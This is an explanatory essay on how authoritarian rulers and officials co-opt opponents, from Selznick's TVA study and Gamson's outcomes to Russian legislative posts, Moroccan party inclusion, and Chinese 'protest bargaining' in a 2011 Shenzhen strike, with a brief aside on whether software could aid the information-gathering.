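# Authoritarian co-optation of opposition and its possible automation

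## What is co-optation?

Co-optation means giving opponents benefits or a place in the system in return for restraint, without giving up control. Governments, companies and parties of every kind do it. Authoritarian rulers use it alongside policing and propaganda, usually by giving jobs, seats and money to people officials pick individually. A newer question is whether artificial intelligence could do some of the selecting and bargaining, making it easy enough that rulers would buy off opponents who might otherwise win a change in policy.

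Suppose a city doubles the price of water. Three residents organise a protest: a schoolteacher who runs the message group, a retired engineer who can explain the tariff, and a shopkeeper whom everyone in the market trusts. For five weeks, several thousand people block the road outside the water utility. Then the mayor offers all three organisers jobs in the city government. They accept, the crowds thin out, and the price of water stays doubled.

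Instead of co-opting the three organisers, the mayor could have had the police arrest them. That would have been targeted repression, the harassment, detention or other punishment of chosen individuals. Or the council could have restored the old tariff and written it into a bylaw. That would have been reform, a lasting change in policy, rights or institutions that addresses the grievance for everyone affected. Co-optation, like repression, leaves the price unchanged, but it benefits the organisers instead of punishing them.

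Cuttner (2015) distinguishes the same responses to dissent, calling them accommodation, repression and co-optation, and points to demands that a government cannot meet in part. A ruler determined to stay in power cannot grant a movement's demand to leave, but the city could cut water prices by half or by a tenth. If the mayor hires the organisers instead, co-optation has replaced a reform that the city could have made.

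To hire organisers well, the mayor's staff need to know who they are and what they would accept. An organiser here is anyone whose work or standing gets others to act together, with or without a formal title, so the staff may court the loudest speaker and miss the shopkeeper. The precision of their search is the share of people they flag as organisers who really are organisers. The staff also have to choose an inducement, meaning whatever they offer a person or group for co-operation or silence. It has to meet the reservation price, the smallest offer the recipient would accept. Much of what they can offer is patronage, meaning jobs, contracts, licences or money in return for political support. Even a well-chosen offer faces the commitment problem, the difficulty of striking a bargain when either side could profit by breaking it later.

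### Sharing power, or only its burdens

The term comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick, according to the sociology dictionary entry *co-optation*. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, the corporation that the United States government set up in 1933 to build dams, control floods and sell electricity in a poor part of the South. *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) quotes his definition of co-optation as the process of "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence. The definition does not mention dictators, and the threatened organisation in Selznick's study was a New Deal agency that advertised its closeness to ordinary people.

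Selznick was sceptical of how the Authority advertised itself. He argued that in practice it had to adapt more to the valley's existing institutions, which could help or obstruct it, than to the valley's people. The Authority then found it convenient to treat those institutions as if they were the people.

Selznick distinguished two ways of bringing outsiders in. An organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs legitimacy or an orderly way to reach the public. In his account, the Tennessee Valley Authority worked through local farmers' associations and committees, whose members took on administrative chores and a share of the public responsibility but did not make the important decisions. An organisation uses informal co-optation when particular centres of power in the community put pressure on it. In this case it gives up some real influence, usually without announcing it.

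The centre of power that mattered to the Authority was the region's agricultural establishment, made up of the state agricultural colleges, their advisory services for farmers, and the farm lobby allied with them. The Authority left much of its farm programme to these groups. Under their influence, it retreated from an early policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, and it came into conflict with other federal agencies, including the one that helped poor and tenant farmers.

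So "without giving up control", in the usual definition, is a matter of degree. Betz stresses that co-operation between organisations creates commitments and dependence, which have unplanned consequences. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on Selznick's legacy, emphasises the other side of his account, in which leaders reproduce already entrenched power by inviting others to share power. The Tennessee case supports both readings, since the Authority changed its policies and the changes benefited people who had been influential before it arrived.

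In the water dispute, formal co-optation might mean putting the three organisers on a consumer advisory board, where they spend their evenings explaining the tariff to angry neighbours. If the mayor privately let the market traders' association set the commercial rate, that would be informal co-optation, and the traders would gain something valuable.

### Access without results

Selznick looked at co-optation from the side of the organisation doing it, while the sociologist William Gamson asked what the challengers got. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he applied two yes-or-no tests, with four possible combined outcomes, to 53 groups that had challenged some authority or opponent in the United States between 1800 and 1945. The first test was acceptance, meaning that the group's antagonists came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for its constituency, for instance by consulting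 it, negotiating with it or bringing its members into their own organisation. The second was new advantages, meaning that the people for whom the group acted got what it was asking for.

| Outcome | Acceptance | New advantages | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Pre-emption | No | Yes | 6 |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 |

Co-optation was the rarest of the four, at about 9 per cent. Most groups got both things or neither. The figure can't be carried over to authoritarian states. Nor does it measure how often American officials bought people off, because Gamson scored whole groups. If a mayor hires three leaders but never deals with their movement as a movement, it is doubtful that the group has gained acceptance, and a careful coder might record the case as a collapse. Some of the 22 collapses could have involved bargains of that kind.

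It is also debatable whether acceptance alone is a defeat. Goldstone (2004) notes that Gamson counted the move from outsider to insider as a form of success, even where the group had won none of its policy goals. A union that gains recognition this year, for example, may win higher wages in the next round. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, by contrast, Holdo and Bengtsson describe co-optation as the use of practices that look co-operative in order to absorb contenders without giving them any new advantages. The contenders no longer appear credible and independent, so they lose their legitimacy and political relevance. On this account, the teacher and the engineer can be co-opted without ever praising the mayor, because they lose their influence once their neighbours stop believing them.

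Pre-emption, by contrast, meets a movement's demand but excludes its organisers. The mayor lowers the price of water but refuses to meet the organisers, perhaps to avoid suggesting that blocking roads works. Everyone who pays a water bill gains, but the movement gets no credit.

### Beside legitimation and repression

Selznick and Gamson both studied a country with competitive elections. Goldstone describes democratic institutions as laws and practices that let people assemble, speak, write and associate freely and take part in decisions through elections or ballots, with an accessible and independent court system to protect those rights. He adds that many inhabitants of most democracies lack full access to these institutions. In an authoritarian regime, or autocracy, citizens cannot remove the ruler through free and fair elections, and courts, press and parties are generally too weak to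 restrain the ruler between elections. Some autocracies hold no multiparty elections. Electoral autocracies hold them but tilt them through control of money, media or the count, so that the ruler rarely risks losing. Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party was a long-lived example, but voters turned the party out in 2000.

*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) attributes the survival of authoritarian regimes to three pillars, each of which counters a different threat. Ordinary citizens may revolt, opposition groups may organise resistance, and powerful insiders may break with the leadership.

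Legitimation is the process of gaining citizens' support, whether out of belief in an ideology or a leader ("diffuse" support) or in exchange for growth, order and services ("specific" support). Repression deals with the opposition and comes in two intensities. High-intensity repression is visible and targets prominent people or large crowds, as when the state jails a party leader or breaks up a mass demonstration. Low-intensity repression includes surveillance, petty harassment, and denying people jobs or places in education. Co-optation ties strategically important actors, above all in the military and business, to the ruling elite through parties and parliaments or through patronage and corruption. After 1988, for example, the Burmese junta let officers run their own domains, which were profitable enough to keep them loyal but too small to make any of them a rival. It also collected incriminating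 evidence against them in case it needed to discipline someone.

Under this scheme, the three water organisers are not candidates for co-optation, because a schoolteacher is not part of the elite as a general is, and opponents are repressed. In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski likewise has rulers legitimise themselves to the masses, repress the opposition and co-opt potential rivals in the elite. But Cuttner and Holdo and Bengtsson apply the word to dissidents and contenders, as Selznick did to outside threats in general. This wider usage fits the water case better because rulers do make offers to their opponents, which a scheme that matches opponents only with repression cannot account for.

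The scheme is more useful for showing how the pillars work together. Gerschewski argues that tying down insiders who might defect leaves fewer people to lead an opposition, while repression makes it riskier for anyone to try. He also counts job denial as repression, so the same job may be both an inducement and a threat. A city that can hire the schoolteacher can also dismiss her and keep other schools from hiring her. He observes that the pillars are usually not self-sustaining. Rulers have to keep supplying money and power, and co-optation weakens when they can no longer pay.

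Josua, in *Co-optation as a Strategy of Authoritarian Legitimation*, instead treats co-optation as a form of legitimation, a substitute for democratic participation that rulers use in a crisis either to strengthen their existing base or to widen it. She studies Jordan in the first half of 2011, during the Arab uprisings, and finds that strengthening the base is more likely to succeed than widening it. One country over six months, with a brief look at its neighbours, is weak evidence for a general rule. If the finding does hold elsewhere, the mayor would have a harder time co-opting the water protesters, who presumably come from outside the base.

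It is still unclear how much the three pillars explain. Lueders and Croissant (2014) tested the model statistically and found that it explained little about survival in competitive autocracies, which started a debate over how to apply the model to data. Co-optation is the hardest of the three to measure. Several international datasets measure repression, but Gerschewski found no ready-made indicator for co-optation and thought informal patronage could be gauged only through the judgement of country experts. Co-optation is hard to observe because a private job offer leaves little trace and, if it works, there is no protest to record.

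### Benefits for a few and benefits for everyone

Targeted co-optation gives benefits to chosen individuals or groups, as with the three jobs the mayor offered. Broad co-optation, which some studies call "nonexclusive," wins acquiescence with benefits open to a whole population, such as welfare or public services. The city would be using broad co-optation if it left the water price unchanged and announced a food voucher for every household.

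Broad co-optation overlaps with what Gerschewski calls specific support. He cites the idea of a "social contract" in Arab states, under which people stayed politically quiet in return for tolerable economic performance, until Tunisians and Egyptians withdrew from it. Calling such a bargain legitimation rather than co-optation makes little practical difference. Whether it counts as reform matters more, and that depends on the grievance. A permanent legal right to food assistance is reform for people protesting about hunger, while a voucher is at best compensation for people protesting about the price of water.

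The two kinds also differ in cost and in the information they require. A government can give everyone a voucher without a list of names, but most of the money goes to households that would never have blocked a road. Paying three salaries costs far less, but someone in the mayor's office has to know which three people to hire. Any technology that supplies this knowledge therefore mainly helps targeted co-optation.

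### Telling the cases apart

Most cases can be classified by who benefits (the organisers, a favoured group, or everyone with the grievance), whether officials changed the rule or only made exceptions to it, and whether the ruler or an official could take the gain back from someone who started protesting again.

| What the city does | Who benefits | Did the rule change? | Does the gain survive displeasure? | Type |
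|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires the three organisers | Three people | No | No | Targeted co-optation |
| Discounts bills in the organisers' district at the mayor's discretion | One district | No | No | Targeted co-optation |
| Gives every household a food voucher and keeps the price | Everyone | Not on water | Only while the mayor keeps funding it | Broad co-optation |
| Restores the old tariff by bylaw | Everyone | Yes | Largely | Reform |

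The third question is the hardest to answer in an autocracy, because a ruler who controls the courts can in principle take back almost anything. Some concessions are harder to take back than others, though. The ruler can dismiss a clerk with a letter, but doubling the water price again would provoke the whole city a second time, which gives the bylaw some protection even if no judge would enforce it.

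Partial concessions are hard to classify under any such scheme, including Gamson's, because his second test allows only a yes or a no. Suppose the council reverses half of the increase for everyone and the mayor also hires the organisers. A single label makes little sense here, since the lower tariff is a partial reform and the jobs are co-optation. An outsider can rarely establish how much each contributed to ending the protest. The mayor wasted three salaries if the tariff cut would have ended it alone; otherwise, the salaries bought off the other half of the demand. A cut that lapses after the next election is easier to classify, because it fails the test of lasting.

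An opponent who takes office to win reform from within is harder still to classify. The engineer might take a job at the utility because he believes he can fix the tariff from there. He may be right, since the agricultural colleges in Selznick's study got inside the Tennessee Valley Authority and changed its policy. But the colleges brought an organised constituency that the Authority needed, while the engineer comes alone to a post that the mayor can abolish, and his neighbours may already have stopped trusting him. His sincerity does not settle whether the bargain is co-optation. The mayor's cynicism does not settle it either, which is why Josua insists on studying how the recipients respond, and some opposition parties do accept seats from a ruler and go on opposing. On the day the engineer is hired, the bargain is co-optation, because only he benefits, the tariff stands and the mayor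 can dismiss him. If two years later his draft becomes a bylaw that lowers the price for everyone, the city will have had a reform that he helped to bring about.

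## What do authoritarian rulers offer, and through which institutions?

The engineer's job at the water utility is about the least an authoritarian government can offer an opponent. An opponent backed by a party or an ethnic group can hold out for a ministry, a parliamentary committee or a licence to contest elections. Rulers hand out most of these through institutions that resemble a democracy's. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) counts such institutions across the world's authoritarian regimes since 1945. About nine in ten regimes had a legislature after 1990, compared with just under eight in ten during the Cold War. Roughly two-thirds had a ruling party in both periods.

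### What is on offer

A cabinet post is usually the most lucrative offer. Ministers draw high salaries and often get cars, houses and first-class travel, according to Meng and colleagues. They also control government contracts, which they can steer to relatives and supporters, so appointing one minister can win the ruler the acquiescence of a whole following. The ruler can normally dismiss a minister by decree. A defence minister, however, deals directly with the officers who command troops, and could respond to being dismissed with a coup, so some rulers keep that portfolio for themselves or leave it vacant.

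Rulers give up less by offering legislative posts, for which Russia has unusually detailed figures. *Inside or Outside the System*, a 2012 conference paper by Turovsky, covers the Communist Party, then the country's largest opposition party, in the national parliament (the State Duma) and all 83 regional legislatures. United Russia, the pro-Kremlin party, held an absolute majority in all but three of the regional legislatures, yet it let Communists hold leadership posts in 33 regions, usually one per region. Of the 47 deputies who received these posts, 15 were vice-chairs, a title with little power. The others chaired committees or commissions, but seldom the budget committee.

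The deputies gain status and a little influence. Turovsky suggests that United Russia gains milder criticism, someone to share the blame for unpopular decisions, and some legitimacy for unfair election results. In the region of Karachaevo-Cherkessia, the Communist Bidzhev protested against the results and then received a committee chairmanship. Such posts last as long as the majority wants. In 2002 the Communists lost six committees and a commission in the State Duma, though one committee head, Nikitin, switched loyalty and kept his post.

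A career in the ruling party can be worth far more than a committee post, but the recipient may lose his old supporters. Turovsky counted 33 regional governors who had won office between 1993 and 2001 as Communists or with Communist backing. Six were still governing in 2012, and five of them had joined United Russia. Joining did not always help. Grebennikov, a Communist, won the mayoralty of Volgograd in 2007, moved to United Russia the next year and for a while ran Vladimir Putin's public reception office in the region. After a new governor arrived, Grebennikov lost the reception office in 2010, and in 2011 the party expelled him and the governor dismissed him as mayor. He appealed to the courts without success, and by then he had also lost the public support he had won as an opponent.

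Rulers can also leave a party's leaders in place and co-opt them by licensing the party. The party may field candidates, raise money and appear in the media as long as it respects certain limits. Russians call such parties the "systemic" opposition. For the Communists, Turovsky writes, co-operation meant better access to the media, fewer obstacles to meetings and less pressure on the businesses that financed them. The ruler gets a critic who competes with more dangerous critics for the protest vote. But the authorities can withdraw the licence or frighten the sponsors, and the benefits are spread unevenly inside the party. In 12 of the 33 regions where Communists held leadership posts, the regional party secretary had personally taken one, while most ordinary members opposed dealing with the authorities at all.

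Rulers can use state jobs and contracts to co-opt people who belong to no party. In Saudi Arabia and other oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, citizens get well-paid public jobs in exchange for forgoing political organisation. This bargain is on the border between targeted and broad co-optation. Employees who oppose the ruler can lose their salaries, and contractors can lose their next tender. Similarly, Turovsky observes that most businessmen who finance Russian opposition parties cannot withstand pressure from the state, so the parties they fund have to collaborate with it.

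### Why either side might break the deal

Six months after the three water organisers take the mayor's jobs, the message group has gone quiet and the shopkeeper's customers talk about other things. The mayor is now paying three salaries to prevent a protest that nobody could organise. He can save the money by dismissing the organisers, and if they foresee this, they may refuse the offer or quietly keep the message group alive as insurance. But if they keep it alive, they could take the salaries and block the road again whenever they wanted more, which gives the mayor a reason not to hire them. The two sides may therefore fail to reach a bargain even if both would prefer it to another month of protest.

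*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) models this commitment problem as a game with three moves. A potential rival either builds a subversive organisation, at cost *c*, or works within the existing institutions. The dictator then decides whether to grant a concession worth *t*, and the rival decides whether to rebel. A rival who has organised but does not rebel still controls a fraction *f* of the value of national office, *O*, perhaps by taxing a district. If he rebels, he incurs a further cost *r* and gains all of *O* with probability *v*.

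A rival who never organised cannot punish the dictator for withholding a concession. The dictator keeps *O* − *t* if he grants it and *O* if he does not, so he grants nothing. A rival who organised and has already received the concession gets *fO* − *c* + *t* if he stays quiet and *vO* − *c* − *r* + *t* if he rebels. Because the concession, *t*, is in both payoffs, it does not affect his choice, and he rebels whenever *vO* − *r* is greater than *fO*.

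Suppose office is worth 100 and the organised rival controls a tenth of it. A rebellion costs him 20 and succeeds four times in ten. Leaving aside what he has already spent on organising, rebellion is worth 20 to him and staying quiet is worth 10. A bribe of 15, which he keeps either way, raises these to 35 and 25, so he still rebels. In this game, the dictator therefore cannot buy off the rivals he fears, and he has no reason to pay the people he could buy.

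A rival can take the money and then resume opposition only if the dictator pays in advance. Jobs reduce this risk more than envelopes of cash do, because an organiser loses a monthly salary if protesters fill the road again. But jobs increase the risk that the ruler breaks the deal, because the organiser has to disband now and trust the mayor to keep paying for years.

### Seats and careers as promises

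In the best-known account of how institutions help, *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007), Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argue that rulers who need outsiders' co-operation, or fear their rebellion, give them a stake in the ruler's survival by bringing them into a legislature with parties. A legislature can supply policy concessions and rents, the private income that comes with a position. In a 2006 article, they explained that a legislature suits this purpose because the ruler controls who gets in, groups can state their demands without seeming to resist, the two sides can bargain out of public view, and the result takes the form of law. In Jordan, for example, King Hussein gave the Muslim Brotherhood some influence over educational and religious policy, and the group moved from denouncing the regime in the streets to pressing its demands in parliament.

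Gandhi and Przeworski examined every authoritarian ruler in power between 1946 and 1996 and found evidence that institutions such as parliaments lengthened their time in office. The sample is large, but rulers choose whether to have a parliament, and those who already expect to last may be the ones who can risk having one.

Magaloni objects that a legislature does not remove the commitment problem. The ruler can still ignore the demands of an opponent who has taken a seat, or expel him, because a single seat carries almost no power. When rulers do listen to opposition deputies, it is usually because the deputies can still summon crowds. The Duma in 2002 is evidence for her view, at least for cases where the majority no longer needs the minority's votes. The Jordanian bargain is harder for her to dismiss, because the Brotherhood received influence over policy as well as seats. However, the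 Brotherhood also had followers who could return to the streets.

Ruling parties may be better at keeping promises because they reward members over the course of a career. Milan Svolik points out in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that they demand tedious work early, such as recruiting, canvassing and attending meetings, and keep the good posts for people who have served for years. After fifteen years, a member has done the work for a reward that he will receive only if the regime survives. He therefore has reason to defend the regime even if he joined out of pure ambition, and the ruler does not have to keep outbidding others for his loyalty. Spreading the same money evenly over the career would buy less loyalty, because a member whom the party had already paid in full would have little to lose by leaving.

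This gives the member a reason to stay, but it doesn't stop the ruler from denying him the post. Magaloni argues that to solve this problem, the ruler has to give up some control over appointments and let the party make them. In her model, a loyal member has a certain chance of promotion in each period, and each office is worth more than the last. This chance is valuable only if the party really decides who gets the posts and the member expects the party to last until he is promoted.

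Many parties fail that test. Meng and colleagues report that many do not survive their founder's death. They also report that parties created by a sitting president are typically his personal instruments, whereas parties that predate the regime have a base of their own. Turovsky describes United Russia as a tool of the executive rather than a ruling party in the usual sense. If so, the value of Grebennikov's party membership depended entirely on his standing with whoever governed the region.

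Meng, Paine and Powell distinguish dividing spoils from sharing power. On their definition, a deal that divides spoils also shares power only if it shifts enough power to the recipient that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. Otherwise they call it a "pure spoils transfer," and they give Gulf public employment as a clear example. If two opponents receive identical ministries but only one could make the ruler regret dismissing him, only that one has a share of power.

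A ruler's promise can be more credible if breaking it would mean fighting an institution, such as a court that investors watch or a parliament that sets the budget. Meng and colleagues find a catch-22 in this. A ruler turns to institutions because nobody trusts his word, but he can easily subvert weak institutions, so nobody trusts those either. In Sudan in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months, but there was little to stop it from breaking the promise. Where institutions are strong, the ruler may fear making even a small concession, because it can grow into one he never meant to make.

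The other source is force, as in Iraqi Kurdistan, where the Kurds' own militia, the Peshmerga, made it risky for Baghdad to go back on autonomy deals. But an armed partner can also attack. When wars with the United States weakened the central government, after 1991 and again after 2003, the Kurds used the government and army they already had to secede in all but name. Some rulers may therefore refuse to share power even when sharing it would keep them in office, because they would rather have all the spoils until they lose power.

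The balance of power can also change after the bargain. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions let a ruler share power with his allies only while the allies' threat to rebel is credible, and that he will abandon the institutions once power shifts markedly in his favor. Their argument concerns insiders, who command troops or provinces. A schoolteacher poses much less of a threat. Co-optation is usually defined as giving benefits without transferring control, which more or less guarantees that she receives only spoils. Her best protection is probably that she costs the ruler little and could start opposing him again.

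### Dividing the opposition in Morocco

Some rulers get more restraint in return for what they offer by deciding which opponents may take part in politics. Lust-Okar (2005), in *Structures of Contestation*, a chapter on Jordan, Morocco and Egypt, argues that opposition groups' willingness to form coalitions and press for change depends on which groups the ruler allows to operate legally. If the ruler allows some groups and bans others, the two kinds of group face different risks from the same demonstration.

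Suppose the mayor recognises the market traders' association as an official partner and bans the street committee that blocked the road. Both groups hate the new tariff. But if the traders call a march, the committee's people will join it and may start demanding the mayor's resignation, and the traders will lose their official status for having started the protest. So they issue a statement instead. The committee has less to lose and would gladly march, but it lacks the numbers without the traders. Recognition gives the traders very little except protection from being treated like the committee, so it becomes more valuable to them the worse the mayor treats the committee.

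Mekouar's *Moroccan Islamists* (2010) applies and extends Lust-Okar's account. It quotes her judgement that Moroccan opposition parties were "capable of mobilizing the masses but unwilling to do so." The parties admitted to formal politics had access to state resources and sometimes a limited role in government, on condition that they supported the system and stayed off the streets. The radicals were excluded and faced repression.

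Morocco's monarchy has changed which parties it includes in politics and which it excludes several times since independence in 1956. It brought the nationalist party, Istiqlal, into government while it suppressed the left. In Mekouar's account, the secret services arrested 5,000 socialist militants in 1963 and killed the socialist leader Mehdi Ben Barka in 1965. The left had to accept the king's supremacy to be readmitted to politics, and the dispute over Western Sahara gave it an opportunity to do so. In 1969 Ali Yata, who led the banned Communist Party, wrote to the king to support his position on the territory. Six years later the state legalised the party.

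The trade unions also changed their behaviour. In 1981 they called protest strikes that came close to insurrection. According to MERIP's *Trade Unions and Moroccan Politics* (1984), they played only a marginal role in the events that followed the government's 1983 austerity measures, because they were too weak and too closely aligned with the monarchy to lead their members forcefully.

Mekouar adds a distinction he finds missing in Lust-Okar, between noisy and quiet loyal parties. He argues that the palace quiets noisy parties by letting them into government, then encourages a new noisy party to replace them. Istiqlal went quiet, so the socialists became the noisy loyal opposition. After the socialists joined the government in 1998, the Justice and Development Party (PJD), an Islamist party, took over that role. The PJD was careful with the palace, and its president, Ahmed Raissouni, had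 to resign after suggesting that someone other than the king might be "commander of the faithful," the monarch's religious title.

The larger Islamist movement al-Adl wal-Ihsan (Justice and Spirituality) stayed outside formal politics because it would not recognise the king's full authority. In 1974 its founder, Sheikh Yassin, sent King Hassan II a letter calling on him to repent. The state put him in a psychiatric asylum for three years and later under house arrest.

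During the 2011 protests, Al-Adl wal-Ihsan marched with the February 20 Movement, the main organiser, while the PJD's leadership stayed away, much as Lust-Okar's argument would predict. In *Killing contention*, Badran concludes from interviews with the movement that reforms combined with limited repression divided and weakened it.

The PJD won the election later that year and headed the government for a decade. In *Jordan and Morocco* (2017), Yom argued that both monarchies had come to welcome elections because holding office would expose their opponents as incompetent. In 2021 Moroccan voters cut the PJD from 125 seats to 13. The result fits Yom's argument, although voters may have had reasons unrelated to any palace plan.

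The line is less useful against people who belong to no organisation on either side of it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes young Moroccans turning away from parties and unions towards leaderless online networks. One such movement, Gen Z 212, led protests in autumn 2025 that, according to IEMed's *Morocco's Gattopardian Paradox*, added to political uncertainty before the elections scheduled for September 2026.

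### Do the institutions do anything themselves?

These arguments may overstate the influence of parliaments and parties. *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (Pepinsky 2013) reviews three prominent books on ruling parties and contrasts them with two lines of theory that treat authoritarian institutions as "epiphenomenal," by-products of deeper political, social or economic relations. For example, a king with a loyal army, a religious title and many jobs to hand out would dominate his opponents with or without a parliament. If he has a parliament and his opponents are docile, his strength may explain both.

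The short essay *Authoritarianism* (Pepinsky, 2014) argues that the same institution can do very different things in different regimes, so a count of legislatures may lump together bodies that have little in common. Pepinsky does not reject such counts, because studies of a single country can mistake its incidental features for essential ones, and only comparison can correct them. But he thinks nobody has yet convincingly combined single-country studies with cross-country comparison.

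MERIP attributes the Moroccan unions' passivity in 1983 to both their weakness and their alignment with the monarchy, which makes it hard to tell whether admitting them made a difference. It did if alignment kept them quiet, but it may not have if they were already too weak to lead anyone.

The Russian evidence is also mixed. In the Duma, the Communists' posts followed the balance of power, roughly as Pepinsky would expect. They lost them in 2002, after United Russia had formed, and were back to six committees after 2011, when United Russia lost its two-thirds majority. In the regions, however, Turovsky found the posts spread rather evenly between places where the Communists were strong and where they were middling. They held posts in 14 of the 30 regions where they had won more than a fifth of the vote, and in 17 of the 43 where they had won between a tenth and a fifth. He thinks the governor's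 attitude and the availability of a well-known local Communist also mattered. Votes are only one measure of power, but the loose match between votes and posts suggests that officials had some choice about whom to admit.

Institutions can also work against the ruler who created them. Christopher Carothers argues in the *Journal of Democracy* that most competitive authoritarian regimes of recent decades have been strikingly unstable, and that their quasi-democratic institutions often contributed to their breakdown. This suggests that a parliament can do more than reflect the ruler's strength. Pepinsky could reply that the ruler had already weakened and the parliament merely reflected this. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need cases in which the institutions changed but the balance of power did not. Such cases are hard to find because rulers seldom change institutions without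 a reason.

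## How do officials buy off a protest in practice?

Protesters typically want wages they are owed, compensation for a demolished house or a water bill they can afford. Few are in a position to ask for a ministry or a parliamentary committee. The official who deals with them usually works for a district or neighbourhood office and wants the road cleared within days. One of the most detailed accounts of how such officials work comes from China, where the Communist Party permits no opposition party that could bargain for the protesters.

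The sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang call the exchange of cash or other material benefits for compliance "protest bargaining." *The Power of Instability* (2013) presents their fieldwork among grassroots officials in Shenzhen and Beijing from 2008 to 2012. In a short conference paper on the same research, *Austerity, Polarity and the Prospect of Regime Change* (2013), Lee translates the usual Chinese phrase as "paying cash for peace." According to Lee, this had become a routine response to unrest over labour, land and property rights, at a time when official statistics showed about 500 protests a day.

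Shenzhen and Beijing are rich cities, and most of the disputes were about money, which is easier to compromise on than a demand for free elections. Lee adds that officials in the countryside behaved more thuggishly and that the state kept suppressing dissident intellectuals, human rights lawyers and any organisation that began to link different classes or localities. In *Playing by the Informal Rules*, Li (2018) uses nationwide protest data and fieldwork at several sites, and likewise finds that the informal norms between Chinese officials and protesters apply unevenly across regions, social groups and periods. The officials were also describing their own work, and may have recalled less violence than there was.

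### From the crowd to the settlement

When a crowd gathers, officials assess how many people there are, how much money is at stake and how likely the dispute is to spread. They can probably leave a dozen workers owed a month's pay to wait for the labour office, but not several thousand workers in an industrial park full of people with the same complaint. Officials then try to calm the crowd and look for its leaders. If they can't find any, they ask the crowd to elect a few. The election lets the protesters choose who speaks for them, but it also gives the officials a short list of names.

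Officials can also use informants. Lee describes networks of party members, civil servants, pensioners and former protest leaders who tell neighbourhood officials about brewing discontent and name the ringleaders in return for small jobs, business opportunities, honorary titles, hiking outfits or costumes for dance competitions. Officials have to keep offering new rewards because people no longer defer to them as they did under Mao.

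Once officials have the leaders' names, they talk to each one about his or her personal circumstances. In the water dispute, the mayor's staff might learn that the schoolteacher has a nephew looking for work. Lee and Zhang report that officials have given jobs to leaders' relatives. The neighbours are less likely to notice a job for the nephew than one for the teacher, so she keeps more of the standing that makes her useful to officials.

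Officials aim for what they call a "realistic" claim, one that they can afford and that protest leaders can persuade the crowd to accept. Districts keep stability funds for such payments. Workers who arrive demanding everything the law promises them may leave with only part of it, believing they were entitled to less than they had thought. Protesters could see that the bargaining was lopsided. Some told Lee that they were agreeing to an "unequal treaty," the Chinese term for the agreements that foreign powers forced on the Qing empire.

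Officials can also move a dispute to a different procedure to settle it faster. Judges impose mediation on people who came to sue, and officials may steer a land dispute into a village election. Lee observes that local officials find it easier to co-opt a protest leader who is elected village head.

Officials keep the threat of force visible throughout. Lee and Zhang found officials protecting the leaders of a protest while police arrested minor participants, perhaps because the officials needed the leaders to persuade everyone else to go home. An arrest also shows a leader what could happen to him and gives officials something to trade. Some officials told the researchers that they would have the police arrest an activist, then ask for his release themselves so that he would start collaborating with them. The activist may never learn that the officials who asked for his release had also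 ordered his arrest.

A settlement can combine a partial remedy for everyone with co-optation of the leaders, as the halved tariff and the three jobs did in the water dispute. If an employer owes workers 10,000 yuan each and offers to pay 6,000, a leader whose nephew gets a job that same week has a private reason to recommend the offer.

Some of the work is finding information, which software might one day speed up, while the rest depends on someone the protesters are willing to talk to. The split in the table is an interpretation of Lee and Zhang's account.

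| Step | What officials need to know | What somebody has to do in person |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the incident | Numbers, the sum at stake, similar disputes nearby | Very little |
| Calm the crowd | What made people angry | Turn up, listen and be believed |
| Find leaders | Whom the others follow | Persuade the crowd to elect someone, if necessary |
| Work on each leader | Family, debts, job, hopes | Win enough trust to make an offer |
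| Agree on a claim | The least the crowd would accept | Get the leaders to agree and to persuade the rest |
| Keep force in view | Whom to arrest and whom to spare | Send police and make the threat credible |

### Twenty-two days in Shenzhen

In December 2011, officials struggled to end a 22-day strike at a Shenzhen factory because they could not find leaders whom its 4,000 workers accepted. Lee and Zhang do not name the factory, but it was almost certainly Hailiang Storage Products, a hard-drive plant owned by Hitachi. The city, month and size match, and a trade union official's speech in their account is nearly the same as one that the World Socialist Web Site reported from Hailiang at the time.

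Hitachi was selling the plant to the American company Western Digital. A worker representative quoted in The Japan Times' *Hitachi sale spurs Chinese strike over severance pay* (2011) said that a Japanese manager had told the workers their past service would be discounted, leaving them with no severance pay. They already had other complaints. According to China Labor Watch (2011), in *1,000 Workers Go on Strike at Hailiang Memory Equipment Company*, basic pay was $228 a month, rising to $260 after six months. Management had cancelled meal and transport allowances and often withheld overtime pay. More than 1,000 workers had struck over overtime in 2007 and disrupted traffic on a main avenue until police dispersed them.

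The new strike began at eleven at night on 4 December. About 1,000 workers blocked the gates, with banners that included "We Also Know Our Rights." A Japanese manager came the next morning and failed to persuade them to go back to work. On 7 December, China Labor Watch reported that neither side had used force and that the factory was giving the strikers food and water. A day later, a company official quoted in AFP's *Hundreds strike in China labour protest* (2011) said talks were continuing.

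WSWS, which openly sided with the strikers, has the fullest account of what followed. On 10 December, with management's approval, 100 riot police tried to storm the warehouse the workers were occupying, and a thousand workers encircled them. After the raid failed, the company promised housing and car subsidies on 19 December to senior office staff and team leaders if they could collect signatures for a return to work, and about 400 of them formed a camp opposed to the strike. It also offered the strikers' elected representatives a few hundred yuan for each striker who signed a return-to-work agreement.

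If this money was a commission for the representatives of, say, 300 yuan a signature, one who brought in 500 colleagues would have made 150,000 yuan, or about seven and a half years of basic pay at the exchange rate of the time. Signatures from all 4,500 workers, the number WSWS gives, would have cost the company 1.35 million yuan. Chinese law sets severance at roughly a month's pay for each year of service, so if the workers had been there for three years on average, severance for all of them would have cost more than 22 million yuan even at the basic wage. The 300 yuan and the three years are guesses, but severance would still have cost far more than the commissions if both were quite wrong.

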